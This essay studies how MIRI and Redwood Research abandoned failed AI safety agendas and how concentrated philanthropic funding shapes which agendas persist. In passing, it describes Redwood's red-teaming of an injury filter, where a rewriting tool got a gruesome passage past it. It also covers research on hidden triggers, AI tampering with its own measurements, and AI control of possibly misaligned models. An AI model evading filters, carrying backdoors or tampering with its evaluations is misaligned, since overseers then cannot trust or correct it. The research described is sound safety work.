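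A sceptic can reasonably fund research on those terms. As an invented example, suppose an agenda has a 5% chance of being worth 100 units and is otherwise worth nothing, while a safer project is certain to be worth 3. The agenda is the better choice because its expected value is 0.05 × 100, or 5 units. But a funder who expects most bets to fail should still take disappointing results into account. If a sound agenda would show visible success within two years half the time, and an unsound one never would, two years without success reduce the 5% chance to 0.025 / 0.975, or about 2.6%. The agenda is then worth about 2.6 units, less than the safer project.

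Open Philanthropy made two more grants. The first, in February 2019, totalled $2,652,500 over two years, including money added that November, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* page. The second, in 2020, was $7,703,750 for general support. MIRI (2020) said the second grant would run for two years and calculated that, with the last instalment of the 2019 grant, it would receive $4.38 million a year, about 60% of its expected budgets for 2020 and 2021.

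Good Ventures, the foundation that funds most of Open Philanthropy's giving, lists most of the 2020 money, $6,243,750, on its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* page. The remaining $1.46 million was originally to come from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. Open Philanthropy later ended its partnership with him, and other funders paid his share.

A committee determined the size of both these grants. As Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* explains, its members were Open Philanthropy staff and trusted outside advisers. They read material from the grantees and discussed it, then each proposed a way to divide a fixed budget, with the option of saving some of it. If the n members proposed v₁, v₂ and so on for a grantee, the grant was:

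grant = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n

If three of five committee members propose nothing for a group, one proposes $5 million and one proposes $10 million, the group receives the average, $3 million, even though a majority would have given it nothing. Averaging protects unusual research that a few members value highly, which was part of its purpose. It also makes a grant likely to shrink gradually as confidence falls, and the grant will end only when no member wants to continue it.

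Open Philanthropy admitted that it was overseeing these grantees less than it ideally would, and warned that other donors sometimes overestimated how deeply it had investigated them. In 2016 it expected to reassess MIRI more thoroughly within about two years. In its published reasons for the 2019 and 2020 grants, it mentioned no new technical review and said only that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before. An average of several people's figures doesn't rest on a single argument, so outsiders can't tell what evidence would have lowered the sum. Open Philanthropy discontinued the committee in February 2022.

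### How the research failed

By the time of the October 2017 grant, MIRI was already moving its main effort to a new programme. Its researchers wanted an alternative to gradient descent, the standard method of training AI models by adjusting them in small steps to reduce their error. They wanted one that would be easier to understand and to align with human intentions. The work required much more programming than Agent Foundations, which continued alongside it. MIRI recruited engineers, including Edward Kmett, a prominent developer in the programming language Haskell.

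Soares described the new programme as closely related to the old one and traced its origins to about 2015, so it was probably not a response to Open Philanthropy's review. He said MIRI's recent financial success had allowed it to try new approaches alongside existing ones, and that none of the researchers expected the work "to die soon". MIRI decided to keep new results private by default, which left funders with even less to evaluate than in 2016.

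In December 2019 MIRI reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results. A year later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main focus. He didn't know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. Part of the problem was speed, because the leaders thought that if work was going too slowly to finish before artificial general intelligence arrived, it was better to try something else.

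Some staff left, some tried to rescue the programme and others explored new ideas. Many at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope in the theory. Because the research was private, outsiders can't judge whether an informed person with no stake in it would have found the evidence decisive. But the secrecy makes the admission more credible, because MIRI could have kept reporting steady progress with little risk of being contradicted.

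| Year | Funding | Research |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Open Philanthropy declines $1.5 million a year and gives $500,000 | Agent Foundations is the main agenda |
| 2017 | $3.75 million over three years | Main effort moves to the new programme |
| 2019 | $2,652,500 over two years | MIRI reports disappointing concrete results |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 over two years | MIRI announces in December that the programme has largely failed |
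| 2021–2022 | Further major support in 2021, no fundraiser | Search for a new plan, with less technical research |
| 2023 | No fundraiser | Move to policy and communication begins |
| 2024 | No fundraiser, $16 million in projected year-end reserves | New strategy announced in January, Agent Foundations team leaves in June |
| 2025 | First fundraiser in six years | Public campaign and policy work |

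### Whether the grants delayed the change

About ten months after the 2020 grant was awarded, with a full year of it still to run, MIRI announced that its research programme had failed. If the grant had locked MIRI into the programme, we would expect MIRI to have defended it until the money ran out. The grant was for general support, so MIRI could change its research without asking for permission or returning any money. A summary of the announcement, *MIRI 2020 Updates and Strategy*, describes MIRI's funding situation as good. MIRI held no fundraiser that winter and said it would make its case to donors once its plans were more solid.

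Open Philanthropy's $7.7 million grant to MIRI was unrestricted, which seems to have made it easier for MIRI to admit that the 2017 research had failed. Open Philanthropy had also given MIRI $150,000 specifically for a programme to retrain people for AI safety work. If it had tied the $7.7 million to the 2017 research in the same way, MIRI would probably have had to renegotiate the grant after admitting failure, and researchers whose salaries depended on the project would have had a strong reason to describe it as promising.

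However, restricted money can protect a line of research when the organisation around it loses interest. MIRI (2024) announced in June that the Agent Foundations team would leave at the end of the month. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had backed the team, had grown more doubtful that such work would produce significant results in time. MIRI's leaders considered making the team an independent group with its own restricted funding, with MIRI handling its legal and financial administration, but decided to part ways with it. General support had let MIRI leave its failed programme easily, but it gave the Agent Foundations researchers no claim on the budget.

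General support also makes it harder for a funder to know what it is paying for. In a comment under *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, an employee said that MIRI values the freedom to try many unusual things without fully justifying each one, and that donors who want a specific product should give MIRI less. Another commenter replied that other nonprofits are just as flexible but still tell donors which projects succeeded and what they cost. The objection is fair, because a group that is free to change its plans can still publish what happened to the old ones.

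Earlier grants may have made it more painful for MIRI to stop, by helping it build a larger team before it had results. Its budget was about $2 million in 2016, and its spending peaked at $7.7 million in 2020, when its team was also at its largest. MIRI still gave up its main programme within about four years of starting it, which is not long for basic research.

### Three years between the failure and the new strategy

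Deciding what to do next took longer. MIRI (2024) says it reduced its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021 and began moving towards public awareness and governance in 2023. Malo Bourgon, its new chief executive, announced the strategy in January 2024 in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, about three years after the statement that the research had largely failed.

In the meantime, MIRI looked for better plans and supported both Agent Foundations and the 2017 programme on a smaller scale. Its staff debated other researchers, wrote down their own reasons for pessimism, and helped set up a shared office for other safety groups such as Redwood Research, which would later change its agenda faster than MIRI did. MIRI sent out no newsletter between July 2022 and its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024).

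One project from this period shows how an open-ended offer can outlast its usefulness. In November 2021 MIRI offered a bounty of more than $1 million for a new kind of dataset. It hoped the dataset would help train models to reveal more of their inner workings, and that the bounty would attract someone who could build an organisation around the task. Neither happened, and MIRI closed the project two and a half years later. MIRI's *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explains that a dataset MIRI could have used in 2022 would not necessarily still be useful more than two years later.

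MIRI's spending fell from its peak to $5.4 million in 2022, its lowest for any year from 2019 to 2023. It therefore spent at least $16.2 million from 2021 to 2023, while it had no settled strategy or was only beginning to carry out a new one. That money also paid for research and writing that MIRI considered useful, so not all of it was the cost of delay.

A long search can be better than staying with a failed agenda. If a group searches for w years without producing anything and then switches, its choice is worth v_new × (T − w − s) under the earlier decision rule. This is better than staying as long as w is less than T × (1 − v_old / v_new) − s. In an autumn 2023 poll, most of MIRI's researchers estimated when artificial general intelligence would arrive, and the median was nine years. If T is 9 and the other numbers are the same as before, the limit on the search is 9 × 0.4 − 0.5, or 3.1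 years. MIRI's leaders had lost most of their hope in the old programme, so its value to them was probably below 0.6 and the limit longer. The calculation supports leaving before choosing a new agenda, but it doesn't show that the search had to take so long.

Comfortable finances may have slowed MIRI's change of direction. MIRI acknowledged that the major support it received in 2020 and 2021, together with its reduced research ambitions, had removed the need to raise money for some time. A group that has to persuade donors every winter must at least describe a plan, but that pressure might also have pushed MIRI into choosing one it didn't believe in. Its leaders were also pessimistic about nearly every other approach to alignment, so they had no obvious agenda to move to.

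The timing of the eventual change is also evidence that the grants did not lock MIRI into its earlier strategy. The 2020 grant covered MIRI's budgets only to the end of 2021, and the new strategy began more than a year later. Bourgon attributes the change to two developments in 2023. Some of MIRI's staff were surprised by how impressive new models such as GPT-4 were, and by how seriously the public and policymakers took the risk of extinction. These models made technical work less likely to finish in time, and the greater concern about extinction made the new strategy more valuable.

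The first strong evidence against the 2017 programme appeared between December 2019 and December 2020. By the end of that period MIRI had decided internally to leave the programme, and it announced the decision on 21 December 2020. If most of the effort had left the programme by the end of 2021, the reallocation took one to two years, which is fairly quick. MIRI was slow to find another agenda, starting its new strategy two to four years after the evidence appeared.

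### MIRI after the change

MIRI now argues that governments should agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. In 2025 its main project was *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, and its governance researchers drafted an international agreement. Its communications team had about seven full-time staff, including both men. In 2026 MIRI launched AI StopWatch, a channel for AI news and analysis.

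The same leaders who had championed the old research chose the new strategy. Bourgon wrote that if an old MIRI belief or strategy turns out to be wrong, the organisation should drop it rather than treat it as part of its identity. Existing skills were harder to carry over to the new work, and MIRI hired new people for communications and governance. One staff member dissented in a footnote to the announcement, arguing that MIRI still had a greater advantage in research over the medium to long term and should concentrate on technical work to support regulation, such as safety standards.

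MIRI's reserves let it begin this work before it knew whether the people who had funded its research would pay for it. In December 2025, MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million (MIRI, 2025). Individual supporters gave $1.8 million, and a matching grant brought the total to $3.4 million, or 56% of the target. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) nevertheless calls this the strongest fundraising result in its history, and reports that further donations helped roughly triple its reserves. Donors eventually supported the new strategy, but if MIRI had needed their agreement in 2023, it might have had to start on a much smaller scale.

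### The case for the original questions

The failure MIRI announced in 2020 was that of the programme it began in 2017, and is little evidence of whether the questions behind Agent Foundations are worth answering. A commenter under *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* was surprised that MIRI would let the Agent Foundations team go while campaigning for a pause in AI development. The commenter argued that the benefit of a pause is the time it provides to solve such problems.

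In the decision rule, a pause would increase T, the useful time left, so research that would arrive too late at the current pace could become valuable. MIRI's leaders have a partial answer. Soares and Yudkowsky think that people should first find ways to enhance human intelligence and leave alignment to their more capable successors. The commenter replied that those successors would presumably benefit from as much earlier work as possible. This is a good argument for keeping a small group of specialists at work, since expertise is hard to rebuild once everyone has left. It is a weaker argument for making the research MIRI's priority, because most of it could wait until a pause had begun, and without a pause it might never be useful.

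In 2016, Open Philanthropy's advisers expected the agenda to be of little use if deep learning soon led to advanced AI. By 2024, the Agent Foundations team's original backers had reached a similar conclusion about timing. But the 2016 assessment was tentative, logical induction later won strong praise, and MIRI moved its main effort elsewhere in 2017, so it would be misleading to call the eight years between the two assessments a reallocation lag. The employee who defended MIRI's flexibility still considered the team a clear success because its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency in AI.

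Scott Garrabrant and the other members of the team left to continue as independent researchers. One of them, Abram Demski, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that the decision process, and later grant and job applications, had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year. In August, more than a month after losing his job, he had not yet found funding but was returning to his research. He faced these disruptions although he was not changing topic. MIRI still supported a small amount of technical alignment research at the end of 2025.

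## Redwood Research's change of agenda after its first projects

Redwood Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, went from serious doubts about its main agenda to a paper on a new one in about a year, whereas MIRI needed about three years to find a new strategy after its main programme failed. Redwood began AI safety research in mid-2021 with six or seven staff. By late 2023 it had given up two lines of work, and most of the people who had worked on them had left.

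Much of this history comes from Buck Shlegeris, who co-founded Redwood, and Ryan Greenblatt, who began working there around December 2021. Both helped make the decisions. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, released in January 2026, they are frank about their mistakes, but they were recalling events from up to four years earlier, and the people who left might describe those events differently.

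### A filter for injuries in fiction

In its first project, Redwood tested whether adversarial training could produce a safeguard that almost never fails. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) used a harmless task to stand in for a dangerous one. One language model read three sentences of a story and wrote the next. A second model, the classifier, scored how likely the new sentence was to describe an injury to a character, and the system discarded any sentence that scored above a threshold. The classifier failed when it let through a sentence that described an injury.

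Academic work on images mostly limited attackers to tiny changes, but Redwood's attackers could write whatever they liked. The classifier first learned from 166,210 labelled passages of fan fiction, about 10% of which contained injuries. Three rounds of attacks followed, and the researchers retrained the classifier after each:

- contractors wrote passages with injuries that the classifier scored as safe
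- GPT-3 paraphrased those passages
- contractors rewrote passages with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements.

The researchers then measured how long contractors needed, on average, to find one failure.

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 20 minutes | 13 minutes |
| After adversarial training | 44 minutes | 26 minutes |

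Adversarial training roughly doubled both measures of how long contractors took to find a failure. The 44-minute figure is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 31 to 67 minutes. Even at 26 minutes per failure, one contractor would find about 18 in an eight-hour day.

On ordinary passages not written as attacks, the classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injuries both before and after adversarial training. With so few misses, the test could not have detected even a halving of the failure rate. The threshold was also so cautious that the classifier rejected about a quarter of harmless passages.

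### Correcting the first account

In August 2022, Filan (2022), in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, introduced Ziegler as the leader of Redwood's adversarial training team. On 17 September, Ziegler published a much less favourable account of the project, writing as dmz (2022), in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project [Redwood Research]*. The team had wanted a system that never produced text describing an injury, as far as it could tell, and had fallen well short. After the paper came out, a colleague used the rewriting tool for about 40 minutes to produce a passage describing a gruesome death. The classifier put the chance of an injury at 0.10%, below the threshold of 0.18%. Ziegler suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier learning to recognise the contractors' style of attack.

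He also wrote that Redwood's original blog post had been "too positive" and that the team regretted giving a misleading impression. Shlegeris later explained that Redwood was competing with Anthropic for staff and felt pressure to look strong and competent. The correction probably made the project easier to leave, because an organisation that has called a project a success has a reason to continue it.

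Ziegler did not consider the result decisive. The team had retrained the classifier only once while collecting attacks with its best tool, and most of those attacks were borderline cases, so better execution might have produced a better result. Redwood therefore tried adversarial training on simpler tasks that a computer could check. It stopped after several months of slow progress.

Academics had spent almost a decade failing at an easier version of the problem, so the failure was arguably predictable. But a group that attempts only what others expect to work will miss some of the most valuable results. Shlegeris mainly regrets the project's length. He wishes Redwood had assumed that its first paper would go badly and had started with something that took a month.

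### Interpretability and causal scrubbing

Redwood added interpretability as a second agenda in late 2021, when it still thought its first project had gone well. Researchers at Anthropic had shared unpublished work that looked promising. Shlegeris also thought the subject suited his talent for inventing mathematical concepts, which he now considers a poor reason for choosing it.

Redwood soon wanted a way to check whether an explanation of a model's behaviour was right. *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, describes the method they developed. Any explanation implies that some differences in the model's internal activity don't matter. The researchers replace parts of that activity with activity from other inputs that should be equivalent if the explanation is correct, then check whether the model still behaves the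 same way.

Redwood Research applied the method to a small model that classifies sequences of brackets. Suppose someone claims that one part of such a model only compares the number of opening and closing brackets. Replacing that part's activity with its activity on another sequence with the same numbers should then make no difference. If the model gets more answers wrong, the explanation has missed something. A simple way to score the explanation would be:

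share explained = (accuracy after replacement − accuracy from guessing) / (original accuracy − accuracy from guessing).

Suppose, as an invented example, that the model was originally right 99% of the time and guessing is right 50% of the time. If accuracy falls to 60%, the explanation accounts for 10/49, or about 20%, of the model's performance above guessing.

By late 2022 Redwood had tested several explanations that researchers had proposed over the years, and the scores were unimpressive. Shlegeris says this "kind of shook us", because he and his colleagues had believed the explanations were good.

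Greenblatt reached a similar view from a largely unpublished study of how small language models choose between "is" and "was" as the next word. He studied this choice because it matters a lot to a model's overall accuracy, whereas researchers often pick behaviour that looks easy to explain. He found many small rules, with layers of corrections to them, and no short description that reproduced the model's choices. He concluded that researchers can correctly identify one mechanism and wrongly take it for the whole explanation.

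### From doubt to a new agenda

In December 2022, during a break in an interpretability training course Redwood was running, Shlegeris spent a week asking himself whether the work still made sense. He and Greenblatt say they grew more pessimistic because they had not advanced the field much and the field seemed to understand less than its papers implied. They also say that for nearly every practical safety problem they considered, the first thing to try did not require an explanation that a person could understand. Shlegeris also thought the agenda made poor use of their interest in what to do when a company has little time or money for safety.

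In the first half of 2023, Redwood looked for problems where access to a model's internals would give a clear advantage. In a project on detecting hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour, simple methods beat complicated ones, but the team was slow to notice. Simple methods also did best in a project on detecting when an AI system has tampered with the measurements used to judge it.

The new agenda grew out of a meeting with Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, who asked what Redwood's researchers would do if they had to align powerful AI systems immediately. Greenblatt worked on the question for two weeks, then for about two months. This led to AI control, research on how to safely use AI models that may be misaligned. Two or three people completed the first paper in about four months, and it came out in late 2023.

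| | Adversarial training | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| First strong adverse evidence | May to September 2022 | Late 2022 |
| Internal decision | After several months on simpler tasks | Gradual, from December 2022 |
| Public announcement | Shortfall acknowledged on 17 September 2022 | New agenda public by late 2023 |
| Movement of effort | By late 2023 | By late 2023 |

For interpretability, the reallocation lag was at most about a year. It was shorter if the projects of early 2023 count as a new agenda, though they still relied on model internals. The lag for adversarial training is harder to date. Only four people stayed on the first project after its first six months, so most of Redwood's effort had probably moved before the bad news, while its leaders thought the project was succeeding.

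### Departures and funding

Redwood had planned to double its technical staff every six months, and by mid-2022 it had about 20 people, including interns and part-time staff. When it wrote the control paper, it had four full-time staff. Some of the others had been temporary. Others left because they were keen on interpretability after Redwood had lost interest in it, and everyone who had worked on adversarial training left too. Shlegeris says many of the departures were wanted on both sides, to varying degrees.

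Redwood's effort moved to the new agenda largely because people left. For example, if nine of an organisation's 12 researchers leave and the other three switch to a new agenda, the whole organisation is working on that agenda, although only a quarter of the original researchers changed topic. This is faster than retraining everyone, but the people who leave have to find other work, and the organisation loses their experience. Redwood's leaders stayed and changed their minds, so the new agenda did not depend on newcomers.

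After the control paper, Redwood's leaders considered dissolving the organisation and joining AI companies to put the paper's ideas into practice, which made it hard to promise anyone a secure job. At one point, Shlegeris and Greenblatt were the only research staff left. When they recorded the podcast in 2025, Redwood had 12 full-time employees.

Open Philanthropy paid for most of the transition. It gave Redwood $9.42 million in general support, which Longterm Wiki's *General Support* dates to November 2021. In August 2022 it added $10.7 million over 18 months. If that term began with the award, it covered the period from the first project's correction to the control paper. Open Philanthropy gave another $5.3 million in 2023, after Redwood's leaders had begun to doubt interpretability. About a third of the money Redwood had received by early 2023 paid for Constellation, an office that Redwood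 ran for itself and other groups.

Like MIRI, Redwood could change its research without a new application because its grants were for general support. Lost funding may still have contributed to the cuts. The FTX Future Fund, a charity financed by a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022, had awarded Redwood $6.6 million, which Redwood never received. Shlegeris and Greenblatt do not mention the lost grant as a reason for the departures.

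### What made the change fast

Redwood's leaders needed to persuade very few people to change the agenda. *We're Redwood Research, we do applied alignment research, AMA* (Buck, 2021) listed three leaders and a three-person board that included the chief executive, Nate Thomas. Shlegeris and Thomas made most hiring decisions until about early 2023. When they lost confidence in an agenda, no department could defend its budget against them. The same control had let them expand too early, when they were overly optimistic about the first project.

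Redwood also had few obligations to publish. Its researchers did not need papers to complete a degree, so they could drop unfinished work as soon as they stopped believing in it. This saved Redwood time but kept evidence from others. Greenblatt's work on "is" and "was" might have helped the teams that invested heavily in sparse autoencoders over the next two years.

The effect of small size is harder to isolate, because Redwood was fairly large when its doubts began and shrank as it changed direction. The benefit of being small was clearer once the new work had started. Greenblatt thinks the control paper went quickly because a few people took full responsibility for it. Its successor took 16 or 17 months, with people joining and leaving. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the second project was technically harder and had only one person working full-time for part of that period.

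Attitude may have mattered as much as structure. Shlegeris says he and Greenblatt kept comparing their results with their original goals and were annoyed when the results fell short, whereas other researchers looked for something good to report. He had worked on the MIRI programme that failed in 2020, so he had already seen a research group abandon its main project.

### Whether Redwood left too early

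Redwood may have judged interpretability on too little evidence. Greenblatt's most detailed study used models with only two to four layers, and he accepts that the results may not fully apply to larger ones. Redwood also lost confidence before the 2023 papers that made sparse autoencoders popular. Greenblatt and Shlegeris both blame many of their failures on inexperience. Shlegeris thinks they should have begun with the simplest experiments nobody had yet tried, and regrets that they did not work on steering models through their internal activity. If poor execution was the main problem, the results are better evidence about Redwood's work than about interpretability in general.

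Other researchers have kept using Redwood's ideas. Geiger (2025) includes causal scrubbing in a general theory of interpretability methods, and Anthropic has since used newer tools to find real faults in its models. A group that stayed with interpretability could therefore have had useful results by 2026.

Recent work also supports Redwood's pessimism. Google DeepMind's team came to the same view about simple methods more than two years after Redwood did, and Nanda argued that without objective tasks researchers can very easily fool themselves. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) tested whether tools that read a model's activity help AI agents predict how changes to a prompt will alter the model's behaviour. Agents with the tools did no better than agents that only read the transcript. The test covers one use of interpretability, but Redwood's leaders expected this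 kind of result when they changed agenda.

In the decision rule, v_old depends on who does the work. It could be low for Redwood, whose leaders thought they were poorly suited to the work, and high for a larger team with better tools. Redwood may therefore have been right to stop working on interpretability even if Anthropic was right to continue. Shlegeris goes further and says Redwood should not have worked on it at all.

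The case that Redwood gave up too soon is arguably stronger for its first project. Anthropic later built constitutional classifiers, which are filters meant to stop people from getting dangerous answers out of a model. Greenblatt thinks Redwood could perhaps have built something similar in 2022 or 2023, and that it might have been a "huge win". Shlegeris thinks the main difference between the two projects is that Redwood's targeted an artificial kind of failure. An Anthropic researcher told him that Redwood's paper had little or no influence on the later work.

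Greenblatt also wonders whether Redwood has overcorrected. It now prefers projects that are likely to work, and he thinks the field as a whole attempts too few ambitious projects. He would like to see, for example, a way to decode the reasoning of future models whose reasoning is no longer in words, which would be a form of interpretability.

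## How concentrated funding affects which agendas last

Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, funded most of Redwood's change of agenda and was covering about 60% of MIRI's budget when MIRI's main programme failed. It is still by far the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety research, so many groups may change agendas at once when its judgement changes, or keep their existing ones if it is slow to change.

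### Who pays for research outside the companies

Manifund, a platform where donors fund public proposals, keeps a list of the main philanthropic funders. These figures, in millions of dollars, come from the November edition of its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026).

| Funder | Background | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly the money of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz | 409 | 1,000 |
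| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to wealthy donors | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | Pooled fund for work in Asia and Europe | No figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | Jaan Tallinn, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | Several donors, advised by part-time evaluators | 0 | 45 |
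| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Several donors, for urgent gaps | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt, mostly for academics | 10 | 20 |
| Four smaller funders | BlueDot Impact, GTR, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund | 7 | 33 |
| Total | | 566 | 1,852 |

Coefficient Giving's share was 409/566, or 72%, in 2025, and would be 1,000/1,852, or 54%, in 2026. Some money appears in two rows because Coefficient Giving funds BlueDot Impact, which makes its own grants. The totals leave out governments, AI companies and many smaller donors.

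The fall to 54% depends mainly on two uncertain forecasts. The OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants, but by November it had not published a list. Longview has taken down the page that stated its $200 million aim. If the OpenAI Foundation gave nothing this year and Longview only matched its 2025 total, Coefficient Giving's share would be 68%.

*We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people). Using $351 million instead of Manifund's figure, which adds up two whole funds in a public database, lowers Coefficient Giving's 2025 share only to 69%. Coefficient Giving also says it is on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. Six months earlier, its *2025 Letter from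 the CEO* (2026) had warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, but it then committed $352 million in August alone.

The people who choose the grants affect research agendas more than the source of the money does. Moskovitz is paying $29 million of the $63 million that SFF recommended in its main 2026 round, but SFF relied on twelve part-time recommenders of its own. One donor's money can therefore follow several judgements. Separate donors can also rely on the same judgement if they share an adviser. *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) says that Open Philanthropy, which published it, was advising more than 20 individual donors on AI safety.

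### One judgement and many groups

Suppose ten groups are working on an agenda when a decisive finding appears against it. Each depends on a funder that has a 50% chance each year of recognising the finding and moving its money elsewhere. On average, a quarter of the groups will still be on the agenda after two years, whether they have ten separate funders or share one. But a single funder will leave either all ten groups on the agenda or none, while ten funders deciding independently will probably leave some.

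| After two years | Ten separate funders | One shared funder |
|---|---|---|
| All ten groups remain | About 1 in a million | 25% |
| Some remain and some have left | 94% | 0% |
| All ten groups have left | 6% | 75% |

Groups working on a failed agenda are much more likely to all stop if they share a funder than if they have separate ones, but they are also much more likely to all continue. If the finding against the agenda is wrong and a shared funder has withdrawn, there may be nobody left in a position to discover the mistake. Real groups are less dependent on one funder than this, because many have several and some act on their own evidence, as Redwood did.

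Funders can be slow too. Open Philanthropy admitted in 2025 that it had taken too long to act on its view that more capable AI made technical safety research more valuable. It was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had independently funded some of this work in the meantime. Favaloro, who made technical grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote that a shortage of staff had held back its grantmaking, though he had also found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to fund.

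Open Philanthropy's giving to technical safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants, Coefficient Giving reports. The funder had concluded that better models made experiments more useful, and that money and talent were now the main limits on progress. It was responding to evidence about AI in general, so the increase shows how fast a large funder can expand a field, but not how fast it would leave a failing agenda.

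### Applicants and the funder's list

By about the start of November 2024, Open Philanthropy's database recorded $28 million in technical grants for that year. An outside analyst who sorted them, mostly by title, found that 68% of the money went to evaluations and benchmarking, which measure what models can do. Most of those grants came from one earlier request for proposals on benchmarks. Recorded funding for other technical work had fallen by about 80% since 2022.

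The database was incomplete, and a later total for 2024 was $46 million. If the two totals cover the same kinds of grant, evaluations received between 41% and 80% of the year's money, depending on what the missing $18 million paid for. In that case, other technical funding could have fallen by as little as 40%. Even so, a single request for proposals seems to have strongly influenced what the largest funder supported that year. Some recipients would have studied evaluations anyway, so the figures don't measure how many people changed topic to get the money. An Open Philanthropy grantmaker also defended the emphasis on evaluations, arguing that seeing what models can do may persuade people to put more effort into safeguards.

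The next request, Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), was broader. It offered roughly $40 million over five months, nearly as much as Open Philanthropy's technical giving in all of 2024. It listed 21 research areas, marked eight as favourites and set a high bar for three others. Applicants could propose other topics, but those on the list had priority.

A funder's list of research topics can favour existing agendas. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that it leaned towards areas its evaluators already knew. It set a high bar for entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence, although it thought it possible that no current approach would be enough. A researcher who shared that worry and wanted to try something new would have found it harder to get funding than one who extended familiar work. The high bar is defensible because new theories are hard to judge, as Open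 Philanthropy had found when it reviewed MIRI's research.

In the same list, Open Philanthropy (2025) also steered applicants away from methods that had done badly. It wanted new ways to find features inside models, and asked applicants to say which weakness of sparse dictionary learning (the family of methods that includes SAEs) they would address. It preferred substantially different techniques to small changes that improved a standard score. Anyone using a model's internals for a practical task had to compare their results with those of the best methods that didn't use them. Applications closed on 15 April 2025, weeks after Google DeepMind's team gave SAEs a lower priority, so the funder and the team had reached similar views at about the same time.

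Open Philanthropy also asked for alternatives to adversarial training, which in language models generalised poorly and reduced general ability. It pointed applicants to an argument by Ziegler, who had led Redwood's injury-filter project, that future work should focus on failures a model can cause only by being competent. Control evaluations, which grew out of Redwood's later agenda, were among its favoured topics. Everyone who read the criteria thus received a lesson from Redwood's disappointing project, much faster than if researchers had needed to find and cite the negative result themselves.

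Grants from the 2025 request typically ranged from $50,000 to $5 million. Myers's work on biomedical scientists suggests that sums of this size mostly attract people whose research is already close to the topic. Switching topics within AI safety is probably easier, but a funder still can't fund research that nobody proposes. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, Coefficient Giving says that it and other funders receive no promising applications for most of the activities they would like to support.

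In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser (2026) writes that his team had to close a request for proposals to put more effort into recruiting people to start new organisations, which takes far more staff time per dollar. Applicants can therefore lose a source of funding without any evidence against their research. He also expects a new grantmaker to move more than $30 million in the first year, so a single appointment can affect several agendas.

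Recruiting founders lets a funder fill gaps that applicants ignore, but it makes the field depend more on the funder's idea of what is missing. In the letter, the chief executive warns against the "strategic funder" trap, in which a funder thinks it has all the answers and treats grantees almost as subcontractors. An organisation created to carry out a funder's plan may find it especially hard to report that the plan was wrong.

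### How long grants slow a funder down

Suppose that all of a funder's grants last L years and that their start dates are spread evenly. If the funder changes its mind and wants to keep its existing promises, the share of its money that it can redirect after t years is:

share redirected = t / L, for t up to L.

A funder whose grants are all the same length and end at evenly spaced times can redirect half its money in half the length of a grant. This takes one year with two-year grants, 18 months with three-year grants and two and a half years with five-year grants. Projects under the 2025 request typically lasted six months to two years, so a funder that made only such grants could redirect most of its money within a year.

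A growing budget makes the delay less important. If a funder's annual giving rises from $351 million to $1 billion and all the extra money goes to new agendas, the old agendas receive the same amount as before, but their share falls to 35%. Rapid growth can therefore hide inertia in existing groups, because the balance of the field changes even if nobody leaves an old agenda.

University grants are among the longest. *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* records Open Philanthropy's August 2016 recommendation of $5,555,550 over five years to launch the centre (CHAI) under the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Open Philanthropy hoped that an academic centre would help establish AI safety as a field and make it easier for researchers to enter it. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* records another $200,000 over two years for graduate students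 and postdoctoral researchers.

The renewal came in January 2021, about seven months before the first five years were due to end. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* lists it as $11,955,246 over five years, which raised annual funding from about $1.1 million to $2.4 million. The amount changed in April 2024, so the original award may have been different.

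If the second term began with the award, it ran until early 2026. Open Philanthropy's commitment to CHAI therefore covered the period when ChatGPT appeared and much of the field turned to language models. The grant did not tie CHAI to a particular method, so the money could outlast an agenda, as MIRI's general support did.

### Why funders still make long grants

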